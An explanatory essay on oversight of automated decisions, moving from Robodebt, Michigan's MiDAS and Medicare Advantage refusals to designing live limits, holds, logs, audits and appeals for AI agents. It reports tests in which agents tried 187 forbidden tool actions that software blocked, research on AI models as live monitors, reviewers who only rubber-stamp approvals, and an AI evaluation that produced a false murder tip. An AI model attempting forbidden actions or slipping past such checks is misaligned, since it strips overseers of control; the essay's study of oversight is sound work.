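Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debt notices automatically from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how an agency can lose appeals for years and carry on. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the government could claim that it had paid the person too much.

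Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she is out of work and correctly reports no income. The software divides her annual earnings of $13,000 by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 over the 13 fortnights she claimed, although she owes nothing.

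The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later admitted that it had no legal basis for debts based on averaging. There is no reliable figure for how many of these people owed nothing, and some may have owed part of the sum. The Federal Court of Australia called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", because officials should have known that many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

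People who received a notice had to disprove the debt, often with old payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, noted that the claims went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. A casual worker whose former employer had closed might have had no way to answer the claim.

Many people appealed and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that the inquiry had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. The government's lawyers had never argued that any law allowed it. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart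 Robodebt-type Maladministration* gives a similar count of 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis of averaging between 2016 and 2022.

That is about one ruling for every thousand people who received an unlawful debt. The rulings helped the people who had appealed but did not stop the software, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

One reason was that the tribunal's first level sat in private and did not publish its decisions. The Canberra Times reports that the cases would have become public if the department had appealed to the second level. It did not appeal, so the next person with the same kind of debt could not learn that others had won.

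The department also had no reliable way to learn from the cases it lost. A manager of its appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, because a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have read the summaries and counted how often the department lost cases over averaging.

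Deanna Amato, with lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt under the scheme in the Federal Court. The government conceded, and the court declared the debt invalid in November 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the scheme's end to 2020, after the court had found it unlawful. Amato's challenge ended the scheme when more than 400 other individual challenges had not, because it produced a public ruling that the government could not ignore.

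### What Robodebt's victims have received

| Redress | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of debts | A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 people |
| Refunds | A$751 million | About 381,000 people who had paid |
| First settlement, 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 people |
| Second settlement, 2026 | A$475 million, plus costs | About 125,000 registered claimants |

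The refunds are part of the withdrawn debts, so the first two amounts overlap. The government had promised both before the first settlement, which mostly compensated people for the time they went without their money. Lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and the court approved the second on 23 June 2026. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) gives the number of claimants, which implies an average of about A$3,800 each.

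People who had not registered by 15 May 2026 get nothing from the second settlement, so even this remedy goes only to people who claim it. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Anyone who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, up to 13 years after the first debts. The government plans to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

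The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That almost exactly equals the withdrawn debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government was never entitled to.

No remedy could undo some of the harm. Many people told the court about their anxiety and shame at being called welfare cheats. One mother said her son had taken his own life after the government demanded repayment of a debt she believes he did not owe.

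The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly says otherwise. American credit-card holders have had similar protection for decades. The Commission also wanted the tribunal to publish important first-level decisions, and the department to tell its most senior official about significant rulings. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* says every agency whose decisions can go to the tribunal should learn from the results, not just the two that ran Robodebt.

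### MiDAS: fraud findings by default

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period that included weeks the person had not worked. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire about the discrepancy. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find fraud without anyone looking at the case.

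Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. Some learned of the finding only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds. Michigan demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped, but an error rate of 44% in fraud findings is also a failure.

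These are error rates, not reversal rates, because the agency re-examined cases whether or not anyone had appealed. In the earlier example, an 85% error rate would make a hearing worthwhile even for the household with other income. The hearing would prevent $4,760 of harm per proposed cut and cost only $435, since few of the people who kept their payments while waiting for it would be ineligible.

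Claimants had 30 days to appeal, which was little help to those who had not seen the notice. A successful appeal cancelled one finding but did not change the software. The agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings in 2015, nearly two years after the launch, when it faced a federal lawsuit over the whole system.

By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. A separate group of claimants fought until 2022 to establish that they could sue Michigan for damages under its constitution. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, nine years after the system began.

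### Hearings that people cannot use

A silent claimant could lose by default in Michigan, and defendants in ordinary American courts lose the same way every day. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, describe how banks, landlords and government agencies with lawyers bring huge numbers of cases against people who have none. The defendants have notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, but many never turn up, so adding another formal right would do little for them.

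Marcus and colleagues would instead require judges to ask questions and draw out the relevant facts, and courts to monitor their own error rates and improve their procedures. They find some support in Turner v. Rogers (2011), a case about a father jailed for not paying child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a free lawyer, but that the state had to provide other safeguards, such as finding out whether he could pay. Most of the proposal goes further than current law. Under it, the agency that used MiDAS would have had to investigate before treating silence as fraud.

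Monitoring can also fail. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied more than 500,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The Board picked cases at random and had a team of skilled lawyers correct legal errors in the draft decisions. Because the selection was random, the reviewed cases should have done better than the rest in later appeals if the programme worked, but they did not.

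Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress that its decisions were accurate. One programme at one agency cannot show that all quality review is useless, but this one shows that an operator can spend money on expert reviewers without measurable improvement, and that outsiders may not notice unless someone compares the results. Ames and colleagues therefore want to combine internal management, pressure from the people affected and intervention by courts.

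Group lawsuits, or class actions, are one way for courts to address systemwide problems. In August 2018 the US court that hears veterans' cases recognised that it could take class actions over such problems, as the American Constitution Society (2018) reports. In a class action, the court can examine why thousands of claims have gone wrong in the same way, which a judge with one veteran's file may never discover.

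### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. Insurers often require approval before a patient receives treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the insurers decided almost 50 million requests for approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, or 6.4%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

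Successful appeals therefore changed a little under 10% of all refusals. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If a quarter of them were wrong, 700,000 patients missed care their plan should have covered, more than twice as many as won an appeal. But nobody has reviewed those cases as Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, so the number could be much higher or lower. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

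The figures are even weaker evidence about AI, because they do not separate refusals that software recommended from those that staff made alone, and insurers were refusing treatment long before they used AI. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need care after leaving hospital had an error rate of 90%, because about that share of appealed refusals were reversed. This treats the reversal rate among appealed refusals as the error rate for all the algorithm's predictions. Testing the claim would require comparing a random sample of those predictions with the care the patients needed.

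The timing still matters whoever made the decision, because a refusal of this kind takes effect before any appeal. A frail patient who goes home too early may fall and break a hip. An insurer can pay the bill later only if the patient found a way to get the care in the meantime.

### Four questions that decide the timing

The American cases depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether later redress could repair it, how likely a mistake is, and how burdensome it would be to wait. The table includes Robodebt for comparison, although Australian courts do not use the Mathews test.

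| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Can later redress repair it? | Risk of error | Cost of waiting | When review should come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop welfare | Loss of food or housing | Only the missed payments | High where facts are disputed | Some extra payments | Hearing first |
| Stop disability benefits | Serious, but other income is possible | Mostly | Lower where medical reports are clear | Extra payments and many hearings | Written reply first, hearing later |
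| Seize unsafe food | Loss of stock | Yes, with money | Moderate | People may fall ill | Prompt hearing afterwards |
| Demand an old debt | Hardship and distress | Partly | High if income is irregular | Very little | Check the facts first |

Robodebt was an easy case on this test. Its automated system could send demands quickly, but that did not make the debts urgent. Some of the alleged overpayments were years old, so spending another month checking payslips would have cost the government almost nothing.

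Automation also makes the risk of error easier to measure in advance, because an agency can run its software on real cases without acting on the results. If Michigan had investigated ten randomly chosen fraud findings before sending any out, it could have expected eight or nine to be wrong.

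## How to combine live limits with appeal

Live control and appeals fail in different cases, so an operator can use each where the other is weak. Under this approach, every automated action gets the strongest check that its speed and reversibility allow. An action counts as fast if its harm arrives before a person could react, and as reversible if the operator can give back what the affected person lost while that still matters to them.

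| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Act first, let people contest it, and suspend the effect while they do. A US cardholder keeps the disputed money while the card issuer investigates | A person hears the case before the action. A US agency must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments |
| Fast | Act at once, then give notice, a quick appeal and full restoration. A platform removes a post and puts it back if the user wins | Use a hard limit, a delay or a ban. EU trading firms' software must block orders of abnormal size |

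The rules are strictest for fast and irreversible actions because a supervisor is too slow to stop them and an appeal can't undo them. A hard limit works if software can measure what matters, such as the size of an order. A numerical limit can't control what an email says, so the operator has to hold each email until someone has read it or forbid the agent to send any. Anthropic chose a ban after the false murder tip, turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

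An operator can often make an action easier to check. Holding a payment for an hour turns a fast action into a slow one, and saving a copy of a file before an agent edits it can make the edit reversible. But a reversible mistake can become permanent if the correction comes too late, as when a platform restores an invitation to a march that is already over.

Speed and reversibility are only a starting point. A mistake that an operator can reverse may still be severe. The risk of error and the harm from waiting also matter, as they do when US courts apply the Mathews test.

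### Deciding what counts as reversible

Before live limits can be combined with appeal, someone has to sort the AI's actions by whether they can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for the tools that AI agents use. The lowest covers actions such as reading a record, and the highest covers irreversible ones, such as sending content to outsiders. An action counts as exactly reversible only if the agent's system has a full record of the earlier state, the system can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

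Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, putting 333 in the lowest class and 115 in the highest. By default, their software prompts a person for approval before an agent uses a tool from the top three classes. It normally treats unrecognised tools as irreversible.

The labels are less certain than they look. Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the draft label for only 75. For 67 of the other 73, the new rating was more cautious. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change.

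Restoring an earlier state can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from a saved copy erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, but someone still had to sort out overlapping edits.

Actions that involve another organisation are harder still to reverse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that an operator cannot reverse a commitment to another organisation without that organisation's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court. An agent can place an order with a supplier in a second, but its operator may need months to get out of the contract. The operator should therefore treat such an order as irreversible unless the supplier has agreed in advance to a cancellation period.

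Sorting actions this way may not reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. In recordings of attacks, their rules would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while the simpler rule would have done so for 18. The other 11 were flagged only because the rules treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Nobody had to answer the requests in these recordings, so the result does not show that people would have refused the harmful actions.

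### How the parts connect

An online marketplace might use software that makes a million decisions a day about its sellers. Most of these decisions would hide a listing, but some would freeze a seller's earnings or permanently close an account.

The marketplace starts with hard limits that contain the worst mistakes even if nobody is watching. Its software cannot freeze more than $50,000 of one seller's money in total without approval, and it cannot erase a closed account's records for 90 days.

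The marketplace then splits its most serious decision in two. If the software flags a seller for suspected fraud, it freezes her earnings at once, because a real fraudster would withdraw them. It closes the account only after ten days, so an honest seller has time to object before she loses her reviews and customers. If she appeals, the account stays open until a reviewer decides, but the money stays frozen. This protects buyers, and a seller who wins her appeal loses only the use of her money in the meantime.

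She can use those ten days only if she knows what to answer. Her notice has to identify the listing, the rule and the evidence, such as supplier invoices that the software classified as forged. It should also include a reference number that matches an entry in the marketplace's action log, which records what information the software used, which version of the rule it applied and whether a person approved the result.

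Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, explain why a log alone does not make an operator accountable. A company may have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no reference number and nowhere to complain. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring, six showed where someone could step in before an action, two showed how to recover from a mistake, and one showed how to challenge an action. Some companies may have controls they do not describe publicly, but developers seem to publish far more about recording what agents do than about correcting mistakes.

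Suppose the seller wins her appeal because the software rejected every invoice with an accent in the supplier's name. The marketplace can search its log for other decisions that depended on the same check, rerun them with a corrected rule and reopen any whose outcome changes. It then pays each affected seller for the time her money was frozen, without waiting for a claim. Robodebt's victims had neither this review of similar cases nor automatic compensation.

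Random audits cover the decisions that nobody contests, but they help only if someone acts on the results.

The parts depend on one another. The seller could not have explained the accent problem without specific reasons, and the marketplace could not have found the other victims without the log. If an appeal doesn't pause the ten-day countdown, it might succeed after the account has closed.

### A million decisions with all the parts in place

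Suppose 2% of the marketplace's million daily decisions are wrong, so the software treats 20,000 sellers wrongly. If 3% of those sellers and 0.5% of the correctly treated ones appeal, the marketplace receives 600 justified appeals and 4,900 unjustified ones. Perfect reviewers would correct 600 of the 20,000 errors, or 3%. They would reverse about 11% of appeals, more than five times the 2% error rate.

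The marketplace adds an audit of 1,000 random decisions and holds the riskiest 1% of decisions until a person checks them. Suppose 20% of the held decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those. Suppose also that the faulty invoice check caused 6,000 of the day's errors, all among the 9,000 decisions that depended on it. Software reruns all 9,000, and staff check 200 of the results.

| Part | Cases people examine | Minutes per case | Staff hours | Errors found |
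|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5,500 | 30 | 2,750 | Up to 600 |
| Random audit | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | About 20, plus an estimate of the total |
| Hold on the riskiest 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 1,667 | About 1,200, before they take effect |
| Reopening similar cases | 200 | 30 | 100 | Up to 6,000 |

The total is about 5,000 hours, which would take about 630 people working eight-hour days. Checking every decision for two minutes would take 33,300 hours. Some errors would turn up in more than one row, so the parts together would find about 7,200 of the 20,000 errors.

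Most corrections come from reopening similar cases, and the benefit lasts. Once the marketplace has fixed the invoice check, the same mistake does not recur the next day, and the error rate drops from 2% to 1.4%. But this only works for errors with a shared cause that someone has identified, so reopening would find nothing if all 20,000 errors had separate causes.

The audit finds the fewest errors, but it is the only part that measures how many there are. If 20 of the 1,000 audited decisions are wrong, the error rate is about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, so there were probably between 11,000 and 29,000 errors that day. Halving the margin would require four times as many cases, or 2,000 hours. The sample would also include only about 20 sellers from a group that makes up 2% of the total, so the marketplace would have to audit extra cases from any group it is worried about.

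The hold's usefulness depends on how well the marketplace can identify risky decisions. If its risk score were no better than chance, the 10,000 held decisions would contain 200 errors instead of 2,000, and reviewers would catch only 120. The marketplace can check the score by comparing the error rate among held decisions with the rate in the audit's random sample.

Even with every part in place, nearly 13,000 of the day's errors would remain. Many might be small, such as a listing hidden for an hour, but there would still be enough of them to justify continued work on accuracy.

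### Layers with different jobs

Gaube and colleagues propose a similar division of oversight into three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI system's report on one patient. In the second layer, a clinical safety officer watches for trends across many patients, and a committee may then limit the system to certain groups. The third layer checks compliance with laws and contracts, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining.

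The layers have to pass information to each other. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake should tell the people able to change the system. In the marketplace, the staff who decide appeals similarly need a way to report recurring errors to the engineers who maintain the invoice check.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that filling in the template revealed risks that people might otherwise have missed, but they did not measure whether doing so reduced harm. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

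A good reviewer of past failures may be a poor live supervisor. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models in both roles in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one test, a model read the full record of a failed task and replaced one action to try to fix it. In the other, it watched a task in progress and could step in once, before an irreversible action such as a refund, without knowing whether the task would fail. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment of the change and let the original agent continue, to see whether the change had helped.

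GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing failures afterwards but the worst of the five tested as live supervisors. On the same tasks, it scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor. A small model with freely available weights was one of the two best live supervisors. These were AI supervisors in a simulation, so the result may not apply to people. But an operator that wants software to watch its agents should test that software on tasks in progress, even if it explains past failures well.

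### Holding one action while the rest continue

Holding an action for approval can stop all of an agent's work. Nannini and colleagues argue that this would tempt organisations to cut back on oversight, and they propose software that would trace which planned actions depend on the held one and pause only those.

For example, an agent organising a conference might need approval to pay for a hall. It could keep drafting the programme and comparing caterers, but it would hold any invitations that name the hall. After the approval, the software would recheck the actions that depended on it, since the date or price might have changed.

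Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system sets the level of oversight for each action as it arises, but parts of the proposal are already in use. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system for managing work orders in which an agent can do other tasks while one action awaits approval. The system saves the exact details of the request, so the agent cannot change the action after a person has approved it.

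Of the 85 tools in that system, 20 require approval. The software also raises an action's risk level if, for instance, the action affects more than ten items or nobody can undo it. Over four weeks, agents made 1,247 calls that changed something, and the software raised the risk level unnecessarily in 23 of them. Pan and Hou describe this as a false-positive rate of under 2%, but they also report that the software raised the level in 18.3% of such calls on average. If that rate applies to these 1,247 calls, there were about 228 increases and roughly one in ten was unnecessary, which is still a low rate for software of this kind. Pan and Hou did not separately measure how much time the selective hold saved or how many mistakes it prevented.

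The evidence for the hard limits is better. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype that combines limits on what agents may do with pauses for human review and a log of every action. One example configuration allows a group of agents to spend $1 and run for three minutes. In 75 test runs, the researchers deliberately showed the agents tools that the agents weren't permitted to use. The agents tried 187 forbidden actions, and the software blocked them all. A script stood in for the human reviewer and approved every request, so the tests show that the software can pause for a reviewer but not that a reviewer would decide well.

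Selective holds may also increase the supervisor's workload. An agent that can do other work while it waits loses little by asking a question early. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that this can make it worthwhile for the agent to ask a person sooner instead of searching for the answer itself. If one person supervises ten such agents, holds that save the agents time could therefore fill that person's queue.

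The order in which the person answers questions also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone is always best, because answering one question delays all the others. Across 864 simulated cases, costs were on average 18% to 31% lower with their method for choosing when to ask and which question to answer first than with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out the fatigue that a long queue would cause.

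### Who answers for each limit

Adding checks can leave nobody responsible for any of them. The engineer who sets a threshold may expect the moderator to catch its mistakes, while the moderator relies on appeals. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found this danger even with only two official overseers.

One test is to ask, for every limit, whether a named person

- owns it
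- can explain why it is set where it is
- can change it
- bears a cost when it fails.

Citigroup's control on price movements appears to have failed the first condition, because nobody reviewed it for two years. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certification without noticing it was faulty, which shows that requiring a named person to sign is not enough. The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash suffered serious consequences but had no power over the car's design.

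The limit's owner should not be someone whose work it restricts. For example, the marketplace's fraud team shouldn't set the $50,000 limit on freezes, though it should be able to ask the owner to change it.

An AI system cannot be the owner because, as Reid and colleagues note, nobody can sanction it or hold it answerable for its actions. An operator may let software adjust a threshold within a range, but a person has to answer for that range.

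The penalty for the owner could be a lower bonus or a poor performance review. It has to apply to needless blocks as well as missed harm, or the safer choice for the owner will always be to block more. It also cannot replace the operator's liability, because a manager's lost bonus does not compensate a seller whose account was closed by mistake, and a company could put all the blame on one manager.

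The owner of a human approval step needs evidence that reviewers are actually evaluating what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, timing their reviews, and planting errors for them to catch. If approval is only a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the operator's policy specifies.

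### Gaming, delay and careless decisions

If an appeal let marketplace sellers go on trading normally, fraudsters would appeal every time. If the share of correctly treated sellers who appeal rose from 0.5% to 5%, the marketplace would receive 49,600 appeals a day, reviewing them would take nine times as many hours, and honest sellers would wait longer. The marketplace therefore suspends only the closure during an appeal and keeps the money frozen, which removes most of the fraudster's reward.

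Operators can manipulate oversight too. For example, a marketplace that chose its own audit sample could pick easy cases. An outside auditor can prevent this by drawing case numbers at random after the decisions have gone out, when staff can no longer take special care over them.

Automatic compensation keeps sellers from profiting from false claims, because the marketplace finds the cases itself, but it may also discourage the marketplace from searching its log. If the marketplace owes each of the 6,000 sellers $50 for the faulty invoice check, discovering the fault costs it $300,000. The law would therefore have to require companies to search their logs, and a regulator would have to check that they do.

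Holding a decision for review takes time and money even when the decision is right. If each of the 10,000 daily holds costs $2 in delay and reviewers earn $30 an hour, the holds cost about $70,000 a day, or about $58 for each of the 1,200 errors they prevent. That is worth paying if a wrong decision would cost a seller hundreds of dollars that no appeal could recover, but it is a waste for a listing that software could restore in a minute.

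The most serious danger is that an operator will treat its appeals process as permission to be careless. Suppose the marketplace saves money on testing and its error rate rises from 2% to 3%, so that another 10,000 sellers a day receive a wrong decision. Justified appeals rise by 300, but unjustified ones fall by 50 because fewer sellers receive a correct decision, so the total rises from 5,500 to 5,750. Errors have increased by half, but appeals have increased by less than 5%, and the extra appeals cost the marketplace about $3,750 a day in reviewers' wages. As in Shavell's model, an operator that pays for so few of its mistakes has little reason to prevent them.

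Managers who watched only the number of appeals could easily miss a change that small. A single day's audit might not reveal it either, because the margins of error around 2% and 3% overlap. But a week of audits would cover 7,000 decisions and narrow the margin to less than half a percentage point, enough to detect the increase. A regulator could require any operator that relies on appeals to publish its audited error rate next to its reversal rate.
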